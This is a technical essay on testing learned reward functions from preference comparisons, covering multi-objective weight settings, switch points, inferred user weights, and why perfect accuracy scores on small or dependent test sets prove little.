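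In simulations, a large $N$ was better when there were few comparisons. With at least 8,192 comparisons, $N = 2$ matched or beat larger values, and with 131,072 it beat $N = 8$ by up to 10 points. On real questions to a chatbot, more data let $N = 2$ match larger values but not beat them. It needed 8,192 pairs to match the accuracy of 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$, but only half as many generated answers. This may be partly because the real test pairs were not spread evenly over all possible answers. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a related result for a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward. In several cases, two random answers out of six made better training pairs than the best and the worst.

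Which candidates to generate also depends on the test. On a dataset about harmful answers, Pukdee and colleagues found that generating more low-scoring answers improved accuracy and generating more high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. They attribute this to mediocre answers covering the range between harmful and acceptable ones, which is where the test pairs differ.

In their earlier paper, they changed only the source of the training pairs. They fitted the same type of reward to 10,000 pairs from each of four collections of written answers, then tested all four rewards on pairs from one of those collections, UltraFeedback. Accuracy was 82.2% for the reward trained on UltraFeedback and 78.4%, 74.8% and 74.0% for the others. The two lowest scores came from collections that focus on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general requests. Connectivity explains only part of this, since the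 collection in second place had higher connectivity than UltraFeedback but smaller gaps. A low score can therefore mean that the training pairs covered different topics from the test pairs.

### A concrete test design

Suppose a team has learned a reward for a robot that clears a table, and wants to know whether it can guide further training.

1. The team collects 100 trajectories from each of four sources: random behaviour, demonstrations with added noise, an early version of the agent and the latest version.
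2. Before forming any pairs, it sets aside 40 trajectories from each source for testing, along with every clip cut from them. Nobody uses these to tune the reward.
3. It draws 200 random test pairs within each source and another 200 across sources, which makes 1,000. The learned reward plays no part in the selection.
4. Two people who supplied no training labels judge each pair independently. At five seconds per judgement, this takes under three hours in total.
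5. The team reports each group separately, next to a length rule and the ceiling range implied by how often the two people agreed. Because pairs within a group share trajectories, the error bars need more care than usual.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Test pairs | Learned reward | Length rule | Range for the label ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 58% | 51% | 60–72% |
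| Noisy demonstrations | 95% | 90% | 95–97% |
| Early agent | 84% | 70% | 85–92% |
| Latest agent | 60% | 52% | 70–82% |
| Across sources | 97% | 96% | 97–98% |

The reward's overall accuracy is 79%, but the most useful result is how its accuracy differs between types of pair. It is close to the ceiling on noisy demonstrations and on pairs across sources, but the length rule is nearly as accurate on both. On the latest agent's behaviour, the reward is only 8 points better than the length rule and probably at least 10 points below the ceiling. The team should collect more comparisons of recent trajectories before training the agent further, then repeat the test with new trajectories from the retrained agent.

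## Testing a reward under different weights for its objectives

The table-clearing robot had a single reward to test, but a reward with several objectives has to work for people who weight them differently. A driver in a hurry and a driver who wants to save fuel can disagree about the same two routes without either being mistaken. A reward function with separate parts for time and fuel ought to predict both drivers' choices once it has their weights. Accuracy therefore depends on the weights as well as on the trajectory pairs, and high accuracy at one setting doesn't guarantee high accuracy at another.

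This matters most when users choose the weights after training, because the same reward function then has to work for users with different priorities. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) describe a household robot that looks for objects. If a child has just fallen asleep, they suggest weights of 0 for speed, 0.3 for exploring the house and 0.7 for safety, so that the robot doesn't bump into things. For a user in a hurry, they suggest a weight of 1 for speed and 0 for the other two.

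### Why testing each objective alone is not enough

Suppose trajectory A has true returns of (3, 0) on two objectives and trajectory B has (0, 2). If a learned reward is correct on the first objective but multiplies every return on the second by ten, B's learned returns are (0, 20).

| Weights | True totals for A and B | Learned totals for A and B | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 | Yes |
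| (0, 1) | 0 and 2 | 0 and 20 | Yes |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 and 1 | 1.5 and 10 | No |

Adding more single-objective comparisons to the test wouldn't expose the error. This reward would score 100% on all of them, because multiplying an objective by ten never changes which of two trajectories scores higher on it.

In a mixture, inflating an objective has the same effect as raising its weight. With equal weights, the learned reward ranks trajectories as the true reward would with weights of 1/11 and 10/11. This causes errors only when the objectives conflict, as they do for A and B. A trajectory that is better on both objectives has the higher total under any positive weights.

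When researchers learn each objective's reward separately, the rewards can easily end up on unrelated scales, because error-free choices don't determine a reward's scale. Rescaling both rewards to the same spread is right only if the true objectives vary equally. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that every linear mixture is correct if each learned return equals the true return times a positive factor shared by all objectives, plus a constant that can differ between them. The example above doesn't meet this condition because its factors differ tenfold.

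A learned reward can also rank trajectories correctly at equal weights but incorrectly at other weights. In the four-answer model of Drago and colleagues, comparisons determine the sum of two objectives but not how strongly they conflict. A learned reward that moves each trajectory's two returns halfway towards their average can fit the answers perfectly if the model's sensitivity to conflict doubles. The ranking at equal weights stays the same, but a user who asks for weights of (0.9, 0.1) gets the ranking that the true reward would give at (0.7, 0.3). A test at equal weights would miss this error, just as single-objective tests miss the inflated reward.

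### Switch points

With two objectives whose weights add up to 1, the weight $w$ on the first objective is enough to describe a setting. If one trajectory leads by $g_1$ on the first objective and trails by $g_2$ on the second, the totals are equal when $w g_1 = (1-w) g_2$, which gives

$$w^* = \frac{g_2}{g_1+g_2}$$

The first trajectory ranks higher above this switch point, and the other ranks higher below it.

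In the running example, route 1 leads by 0.3 on efficiency and trails by 0.8 on sustainability. If the weights sum to 1, the ranking switches when the weight on efficiency is 0.8/1.1 = 0.727. The driver's weights of (2, 1) put 0.667 on efficiency, which is slightly too low for route 1 to rank first. If a learned reward underestimates the difference in fuel, so that route 1 trails by only 0.6 on sustainability, its switch point is 0.6/0.9 = 0.667, and it misranks the routes at every weight between 0.667 and 0.727. A test on a grid in steps of 0.2 would miss this error because no grid point falls in that range. The table shows route 1's total minus route 2's.

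| Weight on efficiency | True difference | Learned difference | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | −0.60 | Yes |
| 0.2 | −0.58 | −0.42 | Yes |
| 0.4 | −0.36 | −0.24 | Yes |
| 0.6 | −0.14 | −0.06 | Yes |
| 0.7 (not on the grid) | −0.03 | +0.03 | No |
| 0.8 | +0.08 | +0.12 | Yes |
| 1 | +0.30 | +0.30 | Yes |

The driver's own weights are exactly at the learned switch point, so the routes tie under the learned reward. A tie tolerance can hide the problem further. With a tolerance of 0.04, both differences at 0.7 count as ties, so a test would record a match.

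If all weight settings are equally likely, the share of settings at which the learned reward misranks a pair like this equals the distance between the true and learned switch points. For the two routes, the share is 6%. For trajectories A and B, the true switch point is 0.4 and the inflated reward moves it to 20/23, or about 0.87, so the share is 47%. A researcher who knows the true returns can calculate this distance for every pair without using a grid. With three objectives, the switch point becomes a line across a triangle of possible settings, and sampling settings at random is easier.

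A coarse grid is probably less risky than the example suggests. Errors near a switch point matter little because the totals are nearly equal there. Taking route 1 at a weight of 0.68 leaves the driver only about 0.05 worse off. A real test also has many pairs. If a learned reward made every fuel difference a quarter too small, at the grid weight of 0.6 it would rank trajectories as the true reward does at 0.667. It would misrank every pair with a switch point between those two weights, and a test with 1,000 pairs would probably include some. A grid is more likely to miss an error that affects only a few pairs, such as misjudging a stretch of road that few routes use.

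### The Firefighters and Roadworld tests

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested learned rewards under several weight settings in two simulated tasks with scripted labels. In one, Firefighters, an agent responds to a high-rise fire. Its objectives are professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, and proximity, meaning saving as many lives as possible. Evacuating people normally earns the maximum of 1 for proximity, but earns less for professionalism as the fire gets fiercer. Assessing the building's condition first earns 1 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity.

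In Roadworld, drivers travel to a fixed destination through a part of Shanghai's road network with 714 segments. The objectives are sustainability (fuel), comfort and efficiency (time). Each segment's costs depend on its road type and are proportional to its length.

The researchers learned a separate reward for each objective from pairs labelled with exact Bradley-Terry fractions. For each objective, they used 10,000 pairs from 9,000 trajectories in Firefighters and 7,000 pairs from 2,500 trajectories in Roadworld. The agents that produced these trajectories acted at random 80% of the time and otherwise chose the best action for the objective. Each trajectory had 50 steps, or fewer if a driver arrived early.

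For the test, they generated 1,000 random pairs of trajectories. At each weight setting, they worked out whether the first trajectory was better than, worse than or equal to the second under the true reward, and checked whether the learned reward gave the same result. Totals within 0.04 of each other counted as equal, which affected fewer than 7% of comparisons. They ran the whole experiment ten times with different random seeds. These are the average accuracies for Firefighters:

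| Weights (professionalism, proximity) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 98.7% |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 98.7% |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 99.2% |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 99.1% |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 99.4% |
| (1, 0) | 99.5% |

In Roadworld, the weight was divided among three objectives in steps of a third, which gives ten possible settings. The accuracy was 100% at all ten, but this is less impressive than it looks because the learned reward took the true costs as its inputs.

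If the two Firefighters rewards had been on very different scales, accuracy should have dropped for the mixtures, but every mixture scored between the two single objectives or level with the lower one. The gap of 0.8 points between the best and worst settings is no larger than the standard deviation between repetitions (about 1 point), so it is only weak evidence that proximity is harder to learn.

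The experiment's design made errors of scale unlikely, though. The exact fractions contain information about scale, and the Firefighters network could only output rewards between −1 and 1, which was the true range for both objectives. Researchers who fit an unrestricted network to plain choices have neither advantage. The Firefighters pairs may also have contained few conflicts between the objectives. Pointless actions, such as trying to evacuate an empty area, lose 1 point on both objectives, as do actions that leave the firefighter incapacitated. If the test trajectories were as random as the training ones, the number of such mistakes probably decided many comparisons, whatever the weights.

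Nine of the ten Roadworld settings give at least one objective no weight, and the tenth weights all three equally, so most three-way mixtures went untested. This made no difference when the learned reward was almost identical to the true one, but it could matter in a harder task.

### Inferring an agent's weights

Few drivers could state their weights, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also inferred weights from behaviour. They used a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that explains what an agent does. Their method starts with a guess at the weights and computes how an agent with those weights would behave. It compares how often that agent and the observed one take each action in each state, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats. The observed agents were simulated, so the researchers could calculate these frequencies directly from the agents'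 policies. With recorded trips, they would have had to estimate them, so their results are closer to a best case.

In Firefighters, the inferred weights were within 0.002 of the true ones, and accuracy ranged from 99.2% to 99.6%. With all the weight on proximity, an almost identical reward scored 99.2% in this test and 98.7% in the earlier one, so differences of half a point are probably noise.

Roadworld was harder. The weights below are for sustainability, comfort and efficiency, in that order.

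| True weights | Inferred weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.012, 0.011, 0.977) | 99.2% |
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.127, 0.695, 0.178) | 98.3% |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.009, 0.982, 0.009) | 99.8% |
| (0.33, 0.67, 0) | (0.286, 0.667, 0.047) | 99.6% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 97.8% |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.941, 0.004, 0.055) | 99.0% |
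| (0.67, 0, 0.33) | (0.615, 0.007, 0.377) | 98.6% |
| (0.33, 0, 0.67) | (0.409, 0.017, 0.574) | 98.1% |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | 98.3% |

The driver in the second row doesn't care about fuel, but the inferred weight on fuel is 0.148, and the weight on time falls from 0.67 to 0.447. The learned rewards for the separate objectives were 100% accurate with the true weights, so the 5-point drop in accuracy must come almost entirely from errors in the inferred weights. In the last row, the inferred weights are nearly perfect, but the accuracy is only 98.3%. The table gives averages over ten repetitions, so errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Accuracy also varied most in that row, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

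Even when the inferred weights were wrong, they reproduced the drivers' visit counts exactly in every repetition. A simulated driver with those weights therefore took the same routes as the original, except where two routes were equally good. This can happen because the number of sensible routes is limited, and each is the best one over a range of weights. If routes 1 and 2 were the only options, a driver's choice of route 2 would show only that their weight on efficiency was below the switch point of 0.727. Random pairs test the weights more strictly because they include bad routes that no driver would choose, and in some of those pairs the better route differs between the true and inferred weights.

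### Correlated objectives hide wrong weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say the method learned the wrong weights because the objectives are correlated. Fuel use and travel time tend to be high on the same roads, so the method can move weight from one to the other without changing which routes are best.

Their fuel and time figures suggest that road type accounts for only part of this. Over the same distance, driving on a residential street uses more fuel and takes more time than driving on a primary road. But driving on a tertiary road uses about a third as much fuel as driving on an "unclassified" one and takes twice as long. Across the six road types, the correlation between fuel and time is only about 0.3. Trip length probably also contributes a good deal, because a longer trip tends to use more fuel and take more time on any type of road.

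The effect of correlation on accuracy can be calculated exactly if the differences in return follow a Gaussian distribution. Let $\delta$ be the list of these differences for a random pair of trajectories, with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Let $w$ be the true weights and $\hat w$ the learned ones. The learned reward ranks the pair correctly when $w\cdot\delta$ and $\hat w\cdot\delta$ have the same sign.

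1. Write $\delta = \Sigma^{1/2}z$, where the entries of $z$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The two totals become $u\cdot z$ and $\hat u\cdot z$, with $u = \Sigma^{1/2}w$ and $\hat u = \Sigma^{1/2}\hat w$.
2. Only the part of $z$ in the plane containing $u$ and $\hat u$ affects the signs, and within that plane $z$ is equally likely to point in any direction.
3. The sign of $u\cdot z$ changes at the line perpendicular to $u$, and the sign of $\hat u\cdot z$ changes at the line perpendicular to $\hat u$. The angle $\theta$ between $u$ and $\hat u$ is also the angle between these lines.
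4. The signs differ in two opposite wedges between the lines. Together the wedges cover $2\theta$ of the full circle of $2\pi$, so the probability of an error is $\theta/\pi$.

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{w^{\top}\Sigma\,\hat w}{\sqrt{(w^{\top}\Sigma\, w)(\hat w^{\top}\Sigma\,\hat w)}}$$

Here $\cos\theta$ is the correlation between the true and learned totals. If the objectives are uncorrelated and have equal variance, it equals the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights.

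The worst mistake with two objectives is to swap the weights, learning (0, 1) when the true weights are (1, 0). If both objectives have the same variance, $\cos\theta$ is then the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.95, $\theta$ is 18.2 degrees and the accuracy is 1 − 18.2/180, or 90%. The table also shows a milder mistake, learning (1/3, 2/3) when the true weights are (2/3, 1/3).

| Correlation between objectives | Accuracy with weights fully swapped | Accuracy with the milder swap |
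|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 95% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 97% |

Fully swapped weights put a pair of trajectories in the wrong order exactly when the two objectives conflict. If the objectives have a correlation of 0.95, this happens in only 10% of pairs. The swapped reward would score 0% on a test restricted to those pairs.

For the driver in the second row of the Roadworld table, the formula predicts an accuracy of 88% if the three objectives are uncorrelated and equally variable, but the measured accuracy was 95.0%. Correlation between fuel and time could explain the higher accuracy, though the actual differences in return may also not be Gaussian or equally variable.

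The correlation may change after the test. A different city might have fast motorways that burn a lot of fuel, or a driver might switch to a car that uses less energy in slow traffic. If the correlation fell from 0.95 to zero, the accuracy of the fully swapped weights would fall from 90% to 50%, even with the same reward function.

### Varying the weights during training

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) addresses the problem of scale during training. Its method, Pb-MORL, learns the rewards for all objectives together. Each label compares two segments under a particular weight setting, and the method applies the Bradley-Terry model to the weighted total of the rewards. At regular intervals, it takes 300 pairs of segments and draws ten weight settings uniformly at random. A scripted labeller judges every pair under every setting, producing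 3,000 labels.

Training on mixtures penalises a reward that gets the relative scale of the objectives wrong. At equal weights, the labeller would prefer trajectory A to trajectory B, and a reward that inflated the second objective tenfold would give that preference a very low probability. However, the 3,000 labels are less informative than labels on 3,000 different pairs. With two objectives, ten labels on one pair only show which of the ten weights are above the pair's switch point, the weight at which the preference flips, and which are below it. If switch points are spread evenly, this narrows each one to an interval 0.17 wide on average. Later rounds add new pairs and new weights.

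Mu and colleagues also prove that comparisons on each objective alone are enough to find the whole Pareto frontier, the set of policies that no other policy beats on every objective. This is consistent with the failure of single-objective tests, because inflating the scale of one objective doesn't change whether one policy beats another on every objective, so the frontier stays the same. The inflation does affect which policy on the frontier is best for a user with particular weights, and single-objective comparisons can't identify that policy.

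Mu and colleagues evaluated Pb-MORL by training agents on the learned reward and averaging their returns over uniformly random weight settings. The evaluation doesn't include preference accuracy. On five tasks, the averages were close to or above those of agents trained on the true reward. Such averages can hide poor results for users with extreme preferences. With three objectives, only 3% of uniform draws give any objective a weight above 0.9, so a reward that failed completely for such users would barely affect the average.

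Pb-MORL also needs a labeller who can judge a pair of trajectories under objective weights such as (0.37, 0.63). A program can do this easily, but I expect few people could do it consistently.

Drago and colleagues group it with methods that effectively reduce the problem to a single objective, because the labeller answers using weights that someone else has supplied.

### Recovering a person's weights from comparisons

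Hwang and colleagues infer a user's weights from that user's feedback instead of asking people to imagine a set of weights. They first train one robot policy on weights drawn uniformly at random for each episode, then freeze it before inferring the user's weights. Their robot searches for objects in simulated houses and has five objectives: speed, short paths, exploring the house, seeing many objects and safety. They collected feedback from people for five scenarios, such as one in which the user is in a hurry, and compared the inferred weights with weights that experts had chosen.

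They also showed other participants a scenario and two trajectories, one generated for that scenario and one for a different one. The win rate is how often participants picked the matching trajectory, and guessing would give 50%.

| Feedback | Cosine similarity to expert weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 comparisons of two trajectories | 0.356 | |
| 50 comparisons of two trajectories | 0.358 | 55.2% |
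| 500 comparisons of two trajectories | 0.897 | |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 0.935 | 65.0% |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 0.862 | 58.8% |
| One demonstration | 0.707 | 55.6% |
| A written instruction, interpreted by ChatGPT | 0.614 | 60.0% |

In a group comparison, the user chooses between two groups of trajectories, each group generated with its own weights, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights. Twenty-five comparisons between groups of two involve 100 trajectories, the same number as 50 ordinary comparisons, but the group comparisons produced weights much closer to the experts'.

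Giving all five objectives equal weight, without using the user's answers, would have worked better than inferring the weights from 20 or 50 ordinary comparisons. Weights can't be negative here, so equal weights guarantee a similarity of at least $1/\sqrt5$, or 0.447, whatever the experts chose, which is higher than the similarity from either number of comparisons. The weights inferred from ordinary comparisons were also more concentrated on a few objectives than those from any other kind of feedback, possibly because the weights have to add up to 1, which limits the scale of the reward. If the differences in return are small, the predicted probabilities stay near 50% for any weights, and the log-likelihood is almost a linear function of the weights. A linear function reaches its maximum at a corner, where one objective has all the weight.

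If the five objectives were uncorrelated and equally variable, the angle formula would give preference accuracies of 85% and 88% for similarities of 0.897 and 0.935. The real accuracies could be quite different, since some objectives, such as speed and short paths, are likely to be correlated. The win rates don't follow the similarities closely either. ChatGPT's weights were less similar to the experts' than the weights from a demonstration were, but they led to a higher win rate.

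### Choosing weight settings for a test

A weight's meaning depends on its objective's units, so researchers should fix the units of each objective before the test and use the same ones for the true and learned rewards. Rescaling the learned objectives separately on the test data could hide the scale errors the test is meant to detect.

If developers know roughly what users want, they should draw the settings from those users' weights. Otherwise, a reasonable test includes each objective alone, equal weights and a random sample of mixtures. A full grid is practical only for a few objectives, because a grid in steps of 0.1 has 11 settings for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Random sampling avoids this growth but rarely produces extreme settings. With five objectives, fewer than 1 in 100 uniform draws gives any objective a weight above 0.8, so researchers need to manually add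 settings for people like the user in a hurry.

With scripted labels, testing more settings takes almost no extra computation, because the program calculates each trajectory's returns once and then only recombines them. Researchers can therefore add settings on either side of the most important switch points, such as 0.70 and 0.75 for the two routes. They should report the results for these settings separately from the average, since they picked them for being close decisions.

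The choice of pairs matters just as much. Researchers should report accuracy separately for pairs where the objectives conflict, along with the share of pairs that conflict. If that share is small, they can look for more conflicts by comparing trips of similar length or by testing in an environment where the objectives are less correlated. They should also report the lowest accuracy across the settings, because an average can hide a group of users for whom the reward works badly. The error bars should account for the reuse of pairs, since testing the same 1,000 pairs at ten settings doesn't give 10,000 independent comparisons.

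Researchers can't set the weights for human labellers, because each person has their own. They can infer a person's weights from some of that person's comparisons and test on the rest. A low score could then come from errors in the rewards for the separate objectives or in the inferred weights. Asking the same person some single-objective questions, such as which trip looked smoother, helps to tell these apart. With only 50 held-out comparisons per person and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is about 5 points, so a difference of a few points between two people's scores could easily be due to chance.

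## What a score of 100 percent shows

The usual standard error for an accuracy $a$ on $n$ pairs is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. At an accuracy of 100%, this formula gives zero for any number of pairs. It estimates uncertainty from the errors in the test, so it doesn't work when there are none, and a perfect score needs a different calculation. Even a perfect score on a large test is usually consistent with many different reward functions.

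### The error rate behind a perfect score

Suppose a learned reward misranks a share $e$ of all the pairs that the test could have included. If the test has $n$ independent pairs, the chance of seeing no errors is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $e$ gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate:

$$e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the error-rate bound of 3/n, where n is the number of comparisons, comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. A reward function with an error rate above this bound would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score.

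| Pairs, all ranked correctly | Upper bound on the error rate | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

A perfect score on eight pairs is weak evidence that a reward function is accurate. A reward function that misranks one pair in ten will still rank all eight correctly 43% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a researcher needs 299 pairs without a mistake.

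The bound also assumes that nobody picked the result because it was perfect. Suppose a team tests 20 rewards on eight pairs each, and each reward misranks 35% of pairs overall. There is nearly an even chance that at least one scores 100%, and the 31% bound would be wrong for that reward. The same problem arises when a paper highlights the perfect rows of a longer table.

### Pairs that share trajectories

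Many tests pair every success with every failure. The results of these comparisons are dependent because a reward function gives each trajectory the same score in every pair. For example, four successes and two failures make eight pairs. If the scores are random, all eight pairs are right whenever the two failures score lowest. This happens one time in 15, since there are 15 equally likely choices for the two lowest of six trajectories. If the eight results were independent coin flips, all would be right only one time in 256.

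If the lowest-scoring success outscores the higher-scoring failure, the reward function must also rank the other seven pairs correctly.

Dependence also weakens the upper bound on the error rate. Suppose the reward scores some failures, the misleading ones, above every success and all other failures below every success. Its error rate is then the share of failures that are misleading. A test with two failures gives a perfect score whenever neither is misleading. If half of all failures are misleading, that happens one time in four. The chance of a perfect score falls to 5% only when 78% of failures are misleading, so the upper bound is 78%, not the 31% that independence would give.

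This is the worst case. Among the eight pairs, we can find two that share no trajectory, and if the trajectories are independent draws, those two pairs are independent too. Putting $n = 2$ into the formula gives 78%. In general, a safe choice for $n$ is the smaller of the number of successes and the number of failures. Real rewards probably don't fail in an all-or-nothing way, so this is pessimistic. But collecting more successes doesn't rule out a kind of failure that the test never included.

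### Perfect scores on five robot tasks

*Event2Reward* tested its model on successes against failures in ten simulated tasks, and the model scored 100% on five of them. The table compares the chance of each perfect score under two kinds of guessing.

| Task | Successes and failures | Pairs | A coin flip for each pair | A random score for each trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 and 8 | 48 | 1 in 281 trillion | 1 in 3,003 |
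| 1 | 4 and 2 | 8 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 15 |
| 2 | 3 and 8 | 24 | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 165 |
| 7 | 5 and 4 | 20 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 126 |
| 9 | 3 and 10 | 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 286 |

The last column is only an analogy, because this model compares two trajectories and picks one without having to give each a fixed score. But a failure that looks like a success will make several pairs harder to judge, so the evidence is probably weaker than the coin-flip column suggests.

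The model ranked 96.3% of the 433 pairs correctly, so it is clearly better than guessing. But the perfect scores don't show that it is better at these five tasks than at the rest. If it were 96.3% accurate on every task and the pairs were independent, it would get a perfect score on eight pairs 74% of the time and on 20 pairs 47% of the time.

For each of the five tasks, the paper gives a 95% interval of [100, 100]. The researchers calculated it with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data:

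1. Within a task, they drew successes at random from the observed ones, with replacement, and did the same for failures. Some trajectories came up several times and others not at all.
2. They weighted each pair by the number of times its success came up multiplied by the number of times its failure did.
3. They recalculated the accuracy, repeated the process 10,000 times, and reported the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

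Resampling trajectories is better than resampling pairs because it accounts for pairs that share trajectories. But a bootstrap can only reuse outcomes already in the data. If the model predicts every observed pair correctly, as it did for the eight pairs of task 1, every resample is also 100% correct and the interval has zero width. The paper warns that such an interval reflects the absence of observed errors and doesn't mean that the true accuracy is certain. On task 3, the model made one mistake in 15 pairs, and the interval runs from 73.3% to 100%.

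The collapse also affects averages. The researchers later trained agents on tasks 1, 3, 7 and 9, where the average accuracy was 98.3%, with an interval of 93.3% to 100%. The lower end is the average of task 3's lower end of 73.3% and three scores of 100%. The interval is too narrow because those three scores add no width to it.

### Swapping the order of the pair

The researchers also showed the model every pair in the opposite order. Accuracy on task 0 fell from 100% to 93.8%, or three mistakes in 48 pairs, so the perfect score depended on which trajectory came first. Overall accuracy barely changed, falling from 96.3% to 95.6%.

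The model made 16 mistakes in the original order and 19 after the swap, but these totals don't show that it changed its choice on 31 pairs. Only two pairs were therefore wrong in both orders. If a pair counts as correct only when the model is right in both orders, the accuracy is 92.4%. Most of the mistakes came from a bias towards the second position. The model was right 92.6% of the time when the success came first and 99.3% when it came second.

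Any model that compares two trajectories directly can change its preference when their order is swapped, so a test of such a model should include both orders. A reward function that scores each trajectory separately doesn't have this problem, because the order doesn't affect its scores.

### What the agents learned

*Event2Reward* also reports how well agents learned with different versions of the reward model. The researchers first trained one network on recordings of normal successes to predict a robot's progress through a task. They then made each version by training that network further with different labels. Preferences identified which of two whole trajectories had succeeded, while progress relations compared moments within one trajectory. For example, a robot has made less progress after it drops a cup than just before.

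The learning score below is the agent's success rate averaged over a training run of about 1.2 million steps. The figures are averages over four tasks with five runs each. The last column covers 46 failed attempts in which the robot lost progress and never regained it, and shows how often the predicted progress was lower after the loss than before it.

| Labels in continued training | Learning score | Success at the last evaluation | Prediction lower after a loss |
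|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 19.6% | 46.1% | 41.6% |
| Progress and preferences | 19.4% | 46.9% | 48.6% |
| Progress and progress relations | 36.7% | 74.7% | 54.5% |
| Progress relations only | 8.3% | 17.9% | 58.9% |
| No learned reward | 14.9% | 27.1% | |

Adding preferences made almost no difference to the learning score, even though the preference model scored 98.3% on these four tasks and 100% with the order swapped. Adding progress relations nearly doubled the learning score. A control given the same mixture of recordings but not using the relations scored 19.1%, so the relations seem to have helped. The results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 14.3 points for preferences and 7.8 for relations, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

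The poorly performing agents never received the reward that had nearly perfect accuracy, so their performance doesn't show how well that reward trains agents. The network had one output for comparing trajectories, which achieved the high accuracy, and another for predicting progress. The agents' reward was the task's own success signal plus the change in predicted progress. Preference training could affect this reward only through the parts of the network that the two outputs shared. When the researchers tested the progress output directly, it was close to chance at recognising lost progress (48.6%).

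The version trained only on relations had the highest score in the last column but produced the worst agents. Its predictions were often in the right order, but they all lay between about 0.001 and 0.005, so they gave the agents almost no signal.

### Why Roadworld's 100% was to be expected

The Roadworld result of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues has much stronger statistics behind it. Even one perfect run on 1,000 test pairs would put the error rate below 0.3%. (The published average over ten runs is 1.000 to three decimal places, which could hide up to four errors in the 10,000 comparisons at each weight setting.)

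The task was easy to learn, though. The labels were exact fractions, and $\log\frac{y}{1-y}$ gives the exact difference between two returns from their label $y$. The true reward for each objective was also one of the model's three inputs, and the model was a weighted sum of those inputs, with nonnegative weights that had to add up to 1. Learning the fuel reward only required moving all the weight to the fuel input.

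Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the reward is linear in $p$ features, exact comparisons among $p+1$ well-chosen trajectories are enough to recover it completely. The trajectories are well chosen if the matrix whose rows list each trajectory's feature totals, followed by a 1, has rank $p+1$. With two features, this means the three trajectories must not lie on a straight line when their feature totals are plotted.

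The driver from the running example shows why this works. Routes 1 and 2 score (−1.8, −2.0) and (−2.1, −1.2) on efficiency and sustainability. Suppose there is also a route 3, a slow road that saves even more fuel, with scores of (−2.6, −0.7). Under the driver's weights of (2, 1), the totals are −5.6, −5.4 and −5.9. The exact label for route 2 against route 1 is 0.550, and for route 2 against route 3 it is 0.622. Each label gives one equation:

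$$-0.3\,w_1 + 0.8\,w_2 = \log\frac{0.550}{0.450} \approx 0.2$$

$$0.5\,w_1 - 0.5\,w_2 = \log\frac{0.622}{0.378} \approx 0.5$$

The solution is $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$, the driver's true weights. In general, $p+1$ trajectories give $p$ independent equations for $p$ unknown weights. Roadworld has three features, so four trajectories would have been enough, and the researchers had 2,500.

A lower score would therefore have pointed to a fault in the code or the training. The 100% score is a useful check that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it is weak evidence about tasks where the reward isn't a simple sum of known inputs. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that in practice researchers usually don't know whether a reward is linear or which trajectories to choose, and will need many more comparisons. People's labels would also be less exact. If someone gave the first comparison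 0.60 instead of 0.55, the solution would move from (2, 1) to about (2.4, 1.4).

### Other ways to reach 100%

A learned reward function sometimes scores 100 percent because of the test rather than the quality of the reward. The pairs may be so easy that the test can't distinguish good reward functions from better ones, or information about the pairs may have leaked into training.

If the tolerance for ties is larger than every difference in return, every pair counts as a tie under both the true and the learned reward, so any learned reward scores 100%. Roadworld's tolerance affected too few comparisons to explain its score. Filtering the pairs can also inflate a score and is harder to spot in published results. If researchers keep only the pairs on which an older model agreed with the labels, a new reward that resembles the older model will look more accurate than it is.

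A perfect score on human labels is a warning sign. If the best possible predictor matches 85% of labels on average, it has at most a 4% chance of matching all of 20 independent labels, and a chance below one in ten million of matching all of 100. Leakage or filtering would be a much more likely explanation.

### Different weights with the same perfect score

Even when a learned reward makes no mistakes on a fair test, many sets of weights will usually fit the results if they record only which trajectory was chosen, rather than the exact fraction of choices each one received.

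We can draw the driver's weights as an arrow from the origin, with efficiency on the horizontal axis and sustainability on the vertical. Only the arrow's direction affects the rankings. If the driver prefers route 2 to route 1, then $-0.3w_1 + 0.8w_2 > 0$, or $w_2 > 0.375\,w_1$. This rules out exactly half of all directions, as any single comparison does. If the driver also prefers route 2 to route 3, then $w_1 > w_2$. The directions that satisfy both conditions form a wedge 24 degrees wide, about 7% of the full circle. With three or more features, the wedge becomes a cone.

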